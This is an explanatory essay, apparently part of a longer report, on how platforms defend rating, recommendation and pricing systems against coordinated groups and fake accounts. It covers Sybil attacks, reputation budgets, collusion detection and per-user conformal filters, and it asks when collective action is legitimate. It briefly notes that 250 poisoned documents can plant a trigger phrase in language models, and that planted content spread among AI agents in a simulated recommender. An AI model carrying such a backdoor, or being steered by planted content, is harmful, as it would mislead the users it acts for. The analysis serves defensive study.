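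Meta has been less open than X about its system. It told the Oversight Board that it had detected no gaming or coordinated inauthentic behaviour. When the Board published its opinion in March 2026, Meta had not yet released the detailed data outsiders would need to check this, although it planned to publish data comparable to X's. Keeping the ratings secret gives Meta some protection, but the basic design is already known because it came from X. The Board recommended that Meta initially leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks until data could show that its safeguards work. In its reply, *Community Notes PAO*, Meta promised to consider the Board's criteria but did not commit to excluding any country. In September 2026, it began testing the system in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, according to The Straits Times.

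Whether publication helps more than it harms depends partly on the defence. A rule that depends on secrecy, such as a hidden limit on how often two accounts may agree, loses value once a group can read it. The second score based on requested ratings is less vulnerable to this, because a group that knows exactly how X calculates it still can't choose whose ratings X will request.

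## Finding and limiting accounts that act together

X can choose whose ratings to request, but it can't be sure that 100 accounts belong to 100 people. Taking the median across users has the same weakness. A platform can respond without changing how it trains its model, either by making influence harder to acquire or by trying to identify accounts that act together and giving them less weight.

### Proving that two accounts are two people

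Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that when computers in a network know one another only through messages and no central authority vouches for identities, one party can pass as several except under unrealistic conditions. A computer in such a network can test newcomers itself or accept those whom other members vouch for, but neither method prevents this.

To limit each party to one account, a test has to be something that one party couldn't pass for two accounts. Suppose a site makes each new account solve a puzzle that takes ten minutes on a cheap phone. Someone with computers 500 times as fast can open 500 accounts in that time. Even someone with one cheap phone can open 144 accounts a day by solving the puzzles one after another. The site could prevent this repeated use of one phone only by testing all its accounts at the same moment, which is impractical if people join every day.

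Vouching fails for a simpler reason. If a site admits anyone three members recommend, three colluding members can get as many fake accounts admitted as they like.

False identities also weaken other defences. If each dishonest person runs ten accounts, a training method that tolerates false records from 1% of accounts can tolerate dishonesty from only about 0.1% of people.

A commercial platform is better placed than the computers in Douceur's model because it can act as the central authority. It still has to tie each account to something outside the platform, such as a phone number, a purchase or a passport. Douceur warns that such protection depends on whoever issues them. In his example, a proposed privacy feature would have undermined a storage system's practice of identifying computers partly by their internet addresses. Researchers have found few ways around the need for an authority.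 *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers by approach, and about half either proposed certification or offered no solution.

Even certification doesn't affect a cartel of real people, such as the #DeclineNow drivers.

### Influence that an account has to earn

A reputation system gives new accounts little influence and increases it as they prove reliable. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami describe the Influence Limiter, a version with a provable limit on damage. Their examples of manipulation include Digg, an article recommendation site where people sold votes on a side market.

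The system predicts how much one particular user, the target, will like each item, and updates the prediction as other people rate the item. Each of those raters has a budget, which works as follows:

1. When an account rates an item, the system records how far the rating moved the prediction.
2. If the target later rates the item, the system checks whether the account's rating made the prediction more or less accurate. It adds any improvement to the account's budget and subtracts any harm.
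3. On the next item, the system limits the account's influence so that it can't do more harm than its budget covers.

Every account starts with a budget of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts that the platform wants to withstand and c is the total damage it will accept from them. An account's harm can exceed its help by at most c/n, so n accounts can do net damage of at most c.

Suppose predictions run from 0 to 1, and the error is the gap between the prediction and the target's rating. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, each new account has a budget of 0.001. A thousand fake accounts can together raise the prediction for one worthless product from 0 to 1. Once the target has tried the product and rated it 0, the accounts have no budget left.

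If fifty real reviewers have each reduced the error by a total of 0.2 through honest ratings, each has a budget of 0.201. Five of them can then push a worthless product from 0 to 1, and all fifty can do it ten times. It would take about 10,000 new accounts to do it ten times. The guarantee still holds, because the reviewers' earlier help offsets all but 0.05 of the harm. But the guarantee limits their net damage across all items and doesn't protect any single one.

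The budget does require a cartel that promotes one worthless product a month to improve other recommendations by the same amount every month. The benefit and harm to the target may roughly cancel out, but a rival manufacturer who loses the top place gets no compensation.

Some damage also goes uncounted. If a group pushes a good product so low that the target never tries it, the target never rates it and the group's budget doesn't shrink. Resnick and Sami list this kind of selection bias as an unsolved problem. They also count only a rating's immediate effect, so a group could mislead the system in ways that cause errors later. Community Notes has no target whose later rating shows whether earlier raters were right. X instead compares raters with the algorithm's own decisions, and Truong and colleagues found that this can discard mostly honest raters.

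Because of this protection, the system ignores much of what honest newcomers know until they have built up a budget. Suppose an accurate rater's budget grows by 10% with each rating. A budget that starts at 0.001 takes 73 ratings to reach 1, and one that starts at 0.000001 takes 145. Protection against a thousand times as many fake accounts therefore only doubles the wait. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows with the logarithm of n/c, and that no other method can do much better. It takes many ratings to distinguish an informed rater from someone who guesses at random.

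Their model implies that no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, so a platform that uses reputation budgets still needs identity checks to limit how many there are.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* applies a similar idea to people who must repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. Its protocol limits the damage each malicious user can do, so a larger group working together can presumably do more damage. An honest user's worst-case loss doesn't depend on how many users there are.

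### Accounts that behave alike

A platform has to compare accounts to find a cartel of real people with good records. According to the Integrity Institute, platforms usually look for clusters of users who behave like each other but very differently from everyone else. The clues include when the accounts act, what they choose to rate and which ratings they give.

These clues mean little without a baseline. Suppose a site has 10,000 notes, and two accounts have each rated 100 of them. If both chose at random, they would share about one note, so an overlap of 40 would be very suspicious. But if both rate only the 200 most popular notes, they will share about 50 by chance. Likewise, a hundred reviews in half an hour look odd in an ordinary week, but not on the evening when Sony announced its account rule for *Helldivers 2*.

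Larger groups leave more evidence. A platform can look for a *clique*, a set of accounts in which every pair overlaps more than expected. Ten accounts form 45 pairs, so a clique of ten is much less likely to occur by chance than one overlapping pair, unless a shared interest explains all 45 overlaps.

X's Community Notes includes a check called "post selection similarity". *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (BetaNews, 2025) reports that X extended its detection in May 2025 to coordination between note writers and raters. When the algorithm finds "anomalous correlations in ratings", those ratings no longer help a note reach "Helpful" status. Social Media Today gives a slightly different account, in which coordinated ratings are treated as if they all came from one user.

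Either version would stop the 41 fake opponents in the earlier example from outvoting the ten real ones. If X counted the 41 as one rater, that side's average would be 1/11, or 0.09, and the note would stay hidden.

X's statement covers only ratings that help a note, but some groups want notes removed. Indicator's *Inside a pro conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes a small pro-Tory network that voted down 97% of the corrective notes on the posts it targeted. A high proportion of the targeted notes lost their "Helpful" status. The 97% figure is weaker evidence of coordination than it looks, because loyal party supporters who have never met might also reject nearly every correction of their own side. The network's choice of posts and the timing of its votes would be better evidence.

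### Most flagged accounts may be innocent

Suppose 1% of a platform's million accounts collude. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

| | Colluding | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Flagged | 9,000 | 19,800 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 970,200 |

Although the detector is right about most accounts, only 31% of those it flags are colluding. If only 0.1% of accounts colluded, the figure would be 4%. In the original example, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.1% for 90% of the flagged accounts to be colluding.

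How much this matters depends on what the platform does with the flagged accounts. Suspending them all would punish 19,800 innocent people, whose rights a later section covers. If the platform only excludes the accounts from its training data, the collective's share falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the platform loses only 2% of its honest data.

That would greatly reduce a group's influence on an average. It would do less against a planted signal that ordinary data never contain, because 1,000 colluding accounts would remain and 250 documents were enough to teach language models a trigger phrase. The 2% of honest data that the platform loses is unlikely to be a random sample, because a detector that looks for similar behaviour will tend to flag close communities, such as the fans of one game.

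Flagging only accounts that fail two tests reduces the number of innocent accounts flagged, but probably by less than it would if the tests made independent mistakes. People who react to the same news tend to act at the same time and choose the same targets, so an innocent account that fails one test is more likely to fail the other. If the mistakes were independent and the second test had the same error rates as the first, both tests would flag 8,100 colluders and only 396 innocent accounts, so 95% of the flagged accounts would be colluding.

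### A cartel that passed for competition

Researchers can rarely measure a detector's errors on real groups because they don't know who was colluding. In *Swimming in Dark Water*, Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026) had an unusual advantage because the cartel they studied had written down its rules.

From January 1999 to March 2005, road-building firms in the Swiss canton of Ticino met every week to decide who would win each contract and what everyone would bid. They favoured firms that were close to the site or had little other work, and so probably had the lowest costs. The other firms submitted higher bids, which they had to be able to justify from the official documents. The order of the bids therefore looked much as it would under competition, but the cartel raised prices by at least 45%.

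Imhof and colleagues applied two standard tests to 103 pairs of colluding firms. The first checks whether two firms' bids still move together after allowing for their costs, and the second checks whether firms respond to the same costs in the same way. The first test flagged 17 pairs and the second flagged 34, including only four that the first had also flagged. A rule requiring both signals would therefore have missed 96% of the colluding pairs. By these counts, a rule requiring only one would have missed 56 pairs, although Imhof and colleagues report 43.

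The second test also did badly after the cartel ended, when it flagged 14 of 26 pairs of firms (54%), compared with 33% during the cartel. The sample is small, but the result gives no reason to think the test could separate colluding firms from competing ones in this market.

The paper argues that simpler checks on how bids are distributed would probably have caught the cartel. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it, and two of its authors have published earlier work on such checks.

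The cartel also distorted the cost estimates that officials might have used to detect it. During the cartel, bids were close to or above the engineers' estimates for each job. After it collapsed, the lowest bids were about 30 percentage points below the estimates, which suggests that the engineers had come to treat cartel prices as normal. A platform that uses its own data to define ordinary behaviour could likewise treat a long-running group's coordination as normal.

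This cartel could disguise its bids without giving up much profit because the tests examined the pattern of bids, while the profit came from their overall level. The Integrity Institute expects searches for accounts that behave alike to become less effective as groups adapt, but it offers no measurements. The Ticino figures come from a different setting, but they show one way this could happen.

According to Imhof and colleagues, many investigations by competition authorities begin with a whistleblower or a cartel member who confesses in return for leniency, and statistical tests then help establish how far the collusion extended. A platform could use reports from members in the same way.

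### Offers that only a partner would accept

A platform can actively look for coordinated groups by creating situations in which members of a group behave differently from strangers. In *Deviate or Not*, Xu, Feng and Fang (2024) work out how many such situations a platform would need to sort all its agents into their coalitions.

In their basic test, one driver, Dan, can pay $1 so that another driver, Ann, receives $2. Dan refuses if they are strangers, but accepts if they belong to a coalition that shares its winnings, because together they gain $1.

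Testing every pair of 1,000 drivers separately would take 499,500 rounds, so the platform combines the tests. Suppose Ann and Dan form one coalition, and Bob and Cat another. In the first round, the platform offers each driver the chance to pay for any driver earlier in the alphabet, and observes only whether each driver accepts at least one offer. Cat and Dan accept, so each has a partner earlier in the alphabet. Bob refuses, so he isn't working with Ann. In the second round, the platform lets Cat and Dan pay only for Ann. Dan accepts, so he is Ann's partner. Cat refuses, so her partner must be Bob. With more drivers, each further round halves every driver's list of possible partners at the same time.

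The number of rounds depends on what the platform observes. Earlier work assumed that it learns one thing per round, which is whether anybody at all would depart from the behaviour it suggested. Xu and colleagues report that the best methods then need a number of rounds on the order of n log n for n agents. There are so many ways to divide n agents into coalitions that it takes roughly n log₂ n yes-or-no answers to identify the right one. If the platform instead sees each agent's response, it gets n answers per round and needs only log₂ n + 2 rounds:

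| Agents | Rounds with one answer per round (order of magnitude) | Rounds with one answer per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 million | 22 |

The figure of 22 applies when the platform can design any game, including one in which a driver's choice may affect hundreds of thousands of others. If each agent can affect or be affected by at most 100 others in a round, the paper's method takes about 20,000 rounds for a million agents. The method is also slower with auctions, because each auction has only one winner and reveals little about the other bidders. With 1,024 bidders and no coalition larger than five, it needs at most 67 auctions.

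The method assumes that members of a group share their winnings, so it suits some groups much better than others. A Sybil operator fits because all the money goes to one person. Xu and colleagues also mention ride-hailing drivers who log off together to trigger higher fares, but these drivers may well keep their own earnings. A driver who does has no reason to give up $1 so that a colleague can have $2. The test would classify the two as strangers, and it would also wrongly classify a generous stranger as a partner.

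The theory also assumes that a coalition always takes the choice that pays the most in the current round. A group that suspected a test could refuse the offer, losing a dollar but avoiding detection.

### Accounts run by AI

AI can do much of the work of running many accounts, although there is little measured evidence of its effect on real platforms. Manipulating one note on X costs about $80 by the earlier estimates, including about $50 for labour. If software did all the work for free, the cost would fall to about $30, nearly all for phone numbers. Cheaper labour therefore makes a platform more dependent on its identity checks. Reputation budgets would still limit net damage, because an AI-run account has to rate accurately to earn influence, but building a good record would take its operator hardly any effort.

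Planted content may also spread between AI agents that act for real users. In *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated a film recommender in which AI agents represented 100 users. Content planted in a quarter of the agents spread quickly to others before the spread levelled off. The simulation doesn't show how often this would happen on a real platform. If it did happen, identity checks wouldn't help, because each compromised agent would belong to a real person who hadn't agreed to take part.

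## Applying a guarantee to each user instead of the whole population

Identity checks, reputation budgets and detection all limit what a group can contribute to a calculation that affects everyone. Sometimes a platform can instead do the calculation separately for each user, so a group of any size changes only its own members' results. De Toni and colleagues propose this for the recommender described earlier, which uses "Not Interested" clicks to limit unwanted videos.

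### How the filter chooses its threshold

Much the same team designed the filter a year earlier and described it in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025). A model gives each video a risk score, which estimates how likely a particular user is to flag it as unwanted. The platform removes videos that score above a threshold and replaces them with videos the user has already watched without flagging. Lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter.

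A user's *risk* is the share of their recommended videos that they flag. The platform wants the average risk to stay at or below a target, t. It chooses the threshold by *conformal risk control*, a general method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced:

1. Hold back some records from Q users, so that the model doesn't train on them.
2. For each possible threshold, work out what share of the resulting list each of these users would have flagged, and add up the shares.
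3. Use the mildest filter for which (sum of shares + 1)/(Q + 1) ≤ t. If no filter qualifies, use the strictest one.

The extra 1 represents the worst case, a new user who flags everything. If the new user comes from the same population as the others, she is equally likely to be any one of the Q + 1 people. Their average risk is at most t, so her expected risk is too. The proof requires that a stricter filter never increases anyone's risk, but it works even if the risk scores are poor. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, the expected risk is at most 2/(Q + 1) below the target, so the filter isn't much stricter than it needs to be.

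### How a collective uses up the allowance

Suppose honest users would flag 1.6% of their videos with no filter, and the platform wants to reduce this by a quarter, so t = 0.012. With Q = 4,000 users, the sum of the shares can be at most about 47. If K = 40 of the 4,000 are hostile and flag everything they see, they contribute 40 to the sum, which leaves only 7 for the 3,960 honest users.

De Toni and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the hostile users' average measured risk is r, the expected risk of an honest user is at most

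t − (K/(Q + 1)) × r,

or zero if this is negative. In the example, the limit is 0.012 − 40/4,001, or about 0.002. Honest users wanted a quarter fewer unwanted videos and get about seven eighths fewer. With 48 hostile users, no threshold would meet the target, and everyone would get the strictest filter.

The formal guarantee still holds, but it doesn't limit how many good videos the filter removes along with the bad ones, and the collective does its damage by increasing that number.

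In practice, members can't easily keep their own risk at 1, because a stricter filter removes many of the videos they flag. Their best plan is to flag the videos with the lowest risk scores, which the filter removes last. They don't need to flag many, because honest users flag so few. In a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, only about 29% of sampled users flagged anything, and 60% of those flagged fewer than one video in a thousand. At a rate of one in a thousand, 4,000 honest users contribute about 4 to the sum, the same as 40 members who each flag 10% of their videos.

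### What the Kuaishou experiment found

The researchers recalibrated the filter with simulated collectives of 0.1% to 1% of the held-back users, or roughly 4 to 40 people. Each member flagged 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the videos they saw. The researchers then measured the quality of honest users' top 20 recommendations using *nDCG*, which is higher when the best videos are near the top of the list, and *recall*, which is the share of all relevant videos that appear in the list. Both run from 0 to 1.

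The paper's "reduction" figures need care, because it divides each drop in quality by the collective's share of users. A reduction of 20 means a drop of 0.20 if the collective has 1% of users, but only 0.02 if it has 0.1%. The table converts some of the results back into ordinary drops, for a platform that aims to cut unwanted videos by 25%:

| Members | Videos each one flags | How they choose | Drop in nDCG | Drop in recall |
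|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 (0.1%) | 0.1% | Lowest risk score | Up to 0.005 | Up to 0.02 |
| About 8 (0.2%) | 10% | Lowest risk score | About 0.10 | About 0.60 |
| About 8 (0.2%) | 10% | Most likes | About 0.02 | About 0.10 |

The 20% loss mentioned earlier, for a collective of 1%, is likewise a drop of up to 0.20 in nDCG. If the score were 0.80 without the collective, a drop of 0.20 would cut it by a quarter. Eight members can cause about half of this damage, presumably because the first few use up most of the allowance.

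Honest users mainly lose recommendations of new videos. When a collective of 1% of users flagged 10% of its videos, up to 80% of the recommendations were videos the user had already watched.

The largest losses are a worst case because they depend on members seeing the risk scores, which they normally can't. De Toni and colleagues suggest that a group could approximate the scores by building a copy of the model from its outputs. Without the scores, members had little effect until they flagged about 10% of what they saw, at which point every strategy caused noticeable damage. But someone who flags 10% of the videos they see is easy to spot, because fewer than 4% of the users who flagged anything flagged even 1%.

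The collective could not suppress a category of its choice. When members flagged every video in one common category, honest users saw no less of it than when members flagged the same number of videos at random. The threshold depends only on how much users flag, so the flags made the filter stricter for all categories. But the experiment kept the risk scores fixed. A real platform would probably retrain its model on the new flags, and the model might then learn to give the targeted category higher scores.

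A stricter filter can also harm some categories more than others by accident. In a test with no collective, users flagged two categories equally often, but the model gave one of them higher risk scores. When the platform aimed to halve unwanted content, that category lost nearly 30% of its exposure and the other lost hardly any.

### A threshold for each user

The proposed remedy is to apply the same rule to each user's own records. A group member who flags harmless videos then gets a stricter filter, but no one else's threshold changes, however large the group is. By contrast, a guarantee that only bounds each user's influence weakens as the group grows. Group members also have little reason to lie, since they would only spoil their own recommendations.

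De Toni and colleagues tested personal filters against a collective of 1% of users that flagged the videos with the lowest risk scores. For honest users, nDCG was up to about 0.3 higher and recall up to about 0.4 higher than with a shared threshold under the same attack. The number of repeated videos fell by about 99%. Both methods met the target, but the personal filters removed or replaced only about 1.5 of the 20 videos on average.

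Some of this improvement would probably occur even without the collective, because a shared threshold suits few people well even when everyone is honest. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* found that heavy reporters had a disproportionate effect on the shared threshold, so people who rarely flagged anything got more filtering than they had asked for. Personal thresholds fix that too. The comparison covers only a platform under attack, so it can't separate this benefit from protection against the collective.

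Heavy reporters can also start a feedback loop under a shared threshold. Some people click "Not Interested" because they are tired of seeing the same videos. Their clicks make the filter stricter, which leads to more repeats and more clicks. With personal thresholds, any such loop stays within one person's account.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expected risk in the theorem is an average over the held-back data and the new case. A shared threshold with t = 0.012 could therefore leave half of all users with no unwanted videos and the other half with a 2.4% rate of them. A personal threshold controls the average for each user, if their tastes stay the same.

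### What a user's own data can support

For a single user, Q is the number of that user's held-back records. The rule requires 1/(Q + 1) to be no more than t, even if the user has flagged nothing. A target of 0.012 requires at least 83 records. Halving the rate for someone who flags one video in a thousand requires at least 1,999. Among users in the Kuaishou data who flagged anything, the median user watched 4,623 videos in the month, so the platform would have to hold back over 40% of that user's records to reach 1,999.

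With too few records, the rule defaults to the strictest filter. A person who has watched 50 videos and liked them all would then see almost nothing new. The experiments used a smaller selection of the data and held back 15% of each user's roughly 530 records, or about 80. Under the formula, 80 records are too few for any target below about 1.2%. The paper reports much lighter filtering than this implies, so the experiments may have applied the target or the correction differently.

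Even a user with enough records to apply the rule can get erratic results. Researchers have studied this in conformal prediction, the older method from which conformal risk control developed. It produces a set of possible answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. With 100 records, the actual probability is typically about three percentage points away from 90%; with 4,000, it is about half a point away. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) argues that when datasets are small, the standard guarantee is a poor guide to what a particular user of the method will get. In simulations for *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (2026), participants who calibrated only on their own 100 records also got highly variable results.

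New users have no records. De Toni and colleagues suggest giving them a preset tolerance for unwanted content and refining it as they click, or copying the tolerance of their friends or of people who behave like them. A preset value is safe if the platform chooses it without using other people's flags. Copying from other users lets a collective regain influence, because its members could befriend newcomers or imitate their behaviour.

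Users also lose some of the benefit of other people's reports. If a disturbing kind of video started to spread, thousands of flags would tighten a shared threshold for everyone, including the large majority who never flag anything. With personal thresholds, each person has to see such videos and flag them before their own filter becomes stricter.

The loss is only partial because the risk scores still come from a model trained on everyone's data. A collective could therefore influence the model to give good videos high risk scores, though the experiment didn't test this. An honest user's personal guarantee holds for any scores, but the filter might have to discard many good videos to meet the target. A platform could prevent this manipulation by training a separate model for each user, but a recommender learns most of a person's likely tastes from other people's data.

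### Sharing some data but not all

A user with little data may do better with a mixture. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, study participants who each estimate their own average by combining their records with a robust average of everyone's. In a simplified form of their result, the best weight to put on the shared average is

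V / ((1 + κ)(V + H)),

where V is the error from using only one's own records, H is how much honest participants truly differ (both measured as variances), and κ is how far hostile participants can distort the shared average.

In the main simulation, each participant has 20 noisy records, with V = 11.25 and H = 4. The best weight on the shared average is 0.74 with no distortion and 0.49 if κ is 0.5. With 2,000 records each, V falls to 0.11 and the weight to less than 0.03, so participants should rely almost entirely on their own data. When 150 of the 600 participants were hostile, the right mixture had half the error of using one's own records alone. The theory covers averages and simple classifiers, so a platform would have to adapt it for filter thresholds. Any weight on the shared average gives a collective some influence over everyone.

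A platform could also keep one threshold and make it harder to distort. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) describes much the same attack in networks of devices, where hostile members report the highest possible scores to inflate a shared threshold. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) divides the held-back data into separate parts, calibrates on each and takes a majority vote, like the partition voting described earlier.

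This would not fix the filter in the example. Forty hostile users could affect 40 parts, so guaranteeing an honest majority would take at least 81 parts. Each part would then have about 49 users, and 1/(49 + 1) is 0.02, already above the target of 0.012. The platform would need more held-back users or a looser target.

### Systems that cannot be divided by user

Personal thresholds work because two people can have different filters without affecting each other. But many of the systems in earlier sections produce one result for everyone. A Steam score is a public record of what buyers thought of a game. Valve could show each visitor a personal prediction instead, but that would be a different product, and *Helldivers 2* players could no longer use the score to protest to Sony. A Community Note is likewise shown to all readers of a post or to none. If X showed each reader only the notes that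 people like them had approved, it would give up the agreement between opponents that the system is designed to find.

In an auction of emission licences, all winners pay the same price. DoorDash could offer two drivers different amounts for the same order, but only one can deliver it, so one driver's refusal still affects the offer the next driver gets.

Even where a platform can give each user a separate result, the user's own data may be the wrong basis for it. A user who lies to her video filter gets worse videos, but a buyer whose price depended only on her own reports would claim to value everything at a few cents. The strategyproof pricing rule described earlier avoids this by setting each buyer's price from everyone else's reports, but a group can then manipulate prices by coordinating its reports. A résumé classifier also needs other people's data, since an applicant can't be the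 only source of evidence about what makes an expert.

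## Which coordinated behaviour a platform should resist

When a system gives everyone the same result, a platform can limit a group's influence only by discounting some people's data, and the data may not show whether those people deserve it. Suppose 400 accounts give a restaurant one star on a delivery app in the same week. A rival restaurant may have paid for the ratings, couriers may be protesting about long waits, or a food critic's followers may have tried a dish she warned them about. All three groups would give the same rating at about the same time, so a robust training method would treat them alike.

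A platform that wants to treat these groups differently needs a criterion from outside the training data. It could ask whether the members deceive anyone about who they are, submit false content, harm third parties or break the platform's rules.

### Testing the criteria on four cases

The table applies these criteria to the #DeclineNow drivers, fans who place a song where it will be recommended most in their playlists, customers whom a seller pays for five-star reviews, and 500 people who agree to report a journalist for harassment to get her suspended from a platform.

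| | Hidden identity? | False content? | Harm to third parties? | Breach of rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers declining orders | No | No | Possibly: slower or dearer deliveries | Not if drivers may refuse orders |
| Fans placing a song | Only if they use extra accounts | Unclear | Slight: other artists lose recommendations | Depends on the service |
| Paid reviews | No, but reviewers hide the payment | Often | Yes: buyers and honest sellers | Usually |
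| Mass reporting | No | Yes, if she harassed nobody | Yes: the journalist and her readers | Usually |

Deception about identity is the easiest criterion to defend, since nobody is entitled to several votes. It covers Sybil operators, who run many fake accounts, but these four groups can all coordinate without any.

A campaign against an innocent journalist differs from one against a real harasser because its claims are false. Falsity is less useful as a test for actions that don't assert anything. A driver who refuses a $3 offer makes no claim that could be false, even if he accepted the same amount last week.

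Harm to third parties is too broad a criterion unless the platform also considers how serious the harm is, because any change to a ranking moves somebody down. In the playlist study, the fans' song rarely displaced one the listener would have wanted, whereas a suspended journalist loses her whole audience on the platform.

Platform rules are at least written down, but the platform writes them and may be a party to the dispute. A DoorDash ban on refusing orders, for example, would not weaken the drivers' case for better pay. Breaking a rule matters more when the rule protects users from each other, as a ban on false reports does.

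Combining criteria works better than using any one alone. A platform has the strongest case for resisting a group that both misleads people who rely on the data and seriously harms them or others. Paid five-star reviews and false reports usually meet both conditions. The drivers mislead nobody, and they withhold only their own work. The fans fall in between, because they may mislead listeners who take a recommendation as a sign of what similar people enjoy.

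### Users who correct a model's mistakes

Even false content can serve a good purpose. *Test-Time Collective Action* imagines a photo-sharing site that tags pictures automatically but makes more mistakes with some users' photos, which then fail to appear in searches. The affected users can't retrain the model, so they work around it:

1. They each submit some public images to the model, pool its answers and train a copy of it.
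2. They use the copy to find a faint pattern for each kind of photo that makes the model more likely to recognise it.
3. They add the right pattern to their own photos before uploading them.

The members submit altered images, yet the tags become more accurate.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They took 1,000 images from the ten categories that the model recognised worst and treated each as one user's photo. When each user could query the model 100 times, users working alone got 55% of the images recognised. Five users who pooled their queries found patterns that got 57% of all 1,000 images recognised. With thousands of queries each, users working alone reached 98% but needed 2.3 million queries in total, while the collective levelled off at 83% and needed only 22,000. Pooling therefore helps most when people can't make enough queries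 to solve the problem alone.

People can also use the same patterns to make the model give wrong labels. In a test where the model labeled photographs of faces by gender, the patterns produced the correct label for nearly everyone they were meant to help. When people of the other gender used them, the model gave the wrong label 65–85% of the time. Misuse was much less effective on the ordinary photographs.

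The paper argues that a platform has little reason to resist such a group, since the platform presumably wants correct tags too. It acknowledges this may change when a system distributes something scarce. If a model selects ten people for interviews, correcting its mistake about one applicant takes a place from another. Correction also doesn't help people who object to the classification itself, such as non-binary people whom a gender classifier can't label correctly.

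### When boosting neglected content helps

Some campaigns try to improve other people's recommendations. TikTok users, for example, have organised to interact with posts about marginalised authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses them. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) work out when such campaigns can succeed. They also surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence what others would see.

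One model starts from a table of how much each user likes each item. The platform can't learn the whole table, so it splits the table into components, each with a strength called a singular value, and drops those below a cutoff. A small group with unusual tastes produces a weak component, so the platform drops it and recommends popular items that the group doesn't like.

Suppose 10,000 readers each love one of 100 popular books, with 100 fans per book, and another 16 readers all love the same niche book and no other. A reader gives a loved book a rating of 1 and every other book a 0. Each popular book has a strength of √100 = 10, and the niche book has a strength of √16 = 4. If the cutoff is 6, the platform learns nothing about the niche book and recommends popular books to its 16 fans.

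Now suppose 100 people, one fan of each popular book, also give the niche book a rating of 0.6. The weakest pattern that includes the niche book now has a strength of about 7.2, so the platform keeps that pattern and recommends the book to its 16 fans. The 100 people still get their own favourites, because 0.6 is less than 1.

The theorem guarantees such an improvement if the niche readers like only that one item, the majority and minority have no liked items in common, each member still rates a favourite above the boosted item, and

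cutoff² < min(s², η²c + f) − η × √n × A.

Here s is the strength of the majority's weakest pattern, c is the number of members, and η is the rating they give. The term f is the sum of the squared honest ratings of the niche item, n is the number of popular items, and A is the highest total rating the members give to any one popular item. In the example, the right-hand side is 36 + 16 − 6 = 46, which exceeds the squared cutoff, 36.

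The last term means that the members need varied tastes. If the 100 members were all fans of the same popular book, A would be 100 instead of 1 and the condition would fail. The platform would mostly see the same people liking both books, and would still recommend the popular book to the 16 niche readers.

When the conditions hold, nobody gets a worse recommendation and the niche readers get a better one. Fedorova and colleagues show that the platform also benefits, whether it values accurate recommendations or total engagement. The engagement result is a weak argument for tolerance, because clicks from fake accounts would also count as engagement. The measure of user welfare leaves out the time members spend on books they don't care about and the authors who lose a recommendation. Niche readers who have no collective to help them are still badly served.

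The paper also tests the idea with a small language model, trained on records from 85,238 users of the book site Goodreads to choose two books out of four for each reader. The simulated collective was 80% of the readers who had shelved one of the 30 most popular books, and its members added books by ten little-read authors. Without the collective, when the alternatives included popular authors, the model recommended Allan Stratton's book to 10% of the test readers who wanted it. With the collective, it recommended the book to all of them. For K.A. Holt, the figure rose from 58% to 96%.

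These results come from only 10 to 26 test readers per author, and few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller groups to succeed too, but they didn't test any. They report that overall accuracy fell by at most 0.2%, but their measure counts a recommendation as at least partly correct if either of the two books was right. Random choices would achieve that 83% of the time, so the measure could easily miss a decline in quality for other readers.

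### The argument against resisting all coordination

These cases support a general argument:

1. Some groups have aims that a platform has no good reason to block, such as correcting its mistakes or seeking better pay.
2. Their members can't achieve these aims alone, because one person's data barely affect the result.
3. A training method that resists every group of a given size also resists these groups.
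4. A platform that uses such a method therefore takes away the members' only effective influence.

The conclusion is that platforms should not try to resist all coordination.

Members may have other means of influence, though. Drivers can strike, campaign for new laws or negotiate through a union, and none of these requires a pricing system that a group can manipulate. The objection is strong where these means work. But DoorDash treats its US drivers as independent contractors, who generally have no legal right to make a company bargain with them.

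A platform could also use evidence from outside its training data to resist only deceptive groups. For example, #DeclineNow stated its demand openly, whereas someone who sells reviews has to hide the payments. But the platform would then be judging disputes in which it has a stake. DoorDash would have to decide whether drivers who raise its costs deserve to be left alone.

*Crowding Out The Noise* raises a related worry, that a platform could use privacy as a pretext for weakening collectives. It reports no specific evidence that any platform has done so, but it cites related conduct, such as employers invoking privacy law to withhold workplace data from worker representatives during bargaining, and large technology firms using privacy to justify excluding others. Private training can greatly reduce a model's accuracy, which would often make it an unattractive pretext. Where the loss is small,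 outsiders would struggle to prove the motive, because the noise added in training also protects users.

Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only a policy of suppressing every group. It does not show that a platform should leave its system open to manipulation, because if 125 volunteers can control how a classifier labels résumés, one person with 125 fake accounts can too.

### People outside the group

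The first argument against coordinated campaigns is that they can harm people who never agreed to them. If freelancers plant a phrase that gets them labeled as experts, a client may hire someone unqualified and a real expert may lose the job. Supporters can point out that these people didn't agree to the platform's original ranking either. However, courts and regulators can hold a company responsible for its ranking, while an informal group may have no one to hold responsible for the harm.

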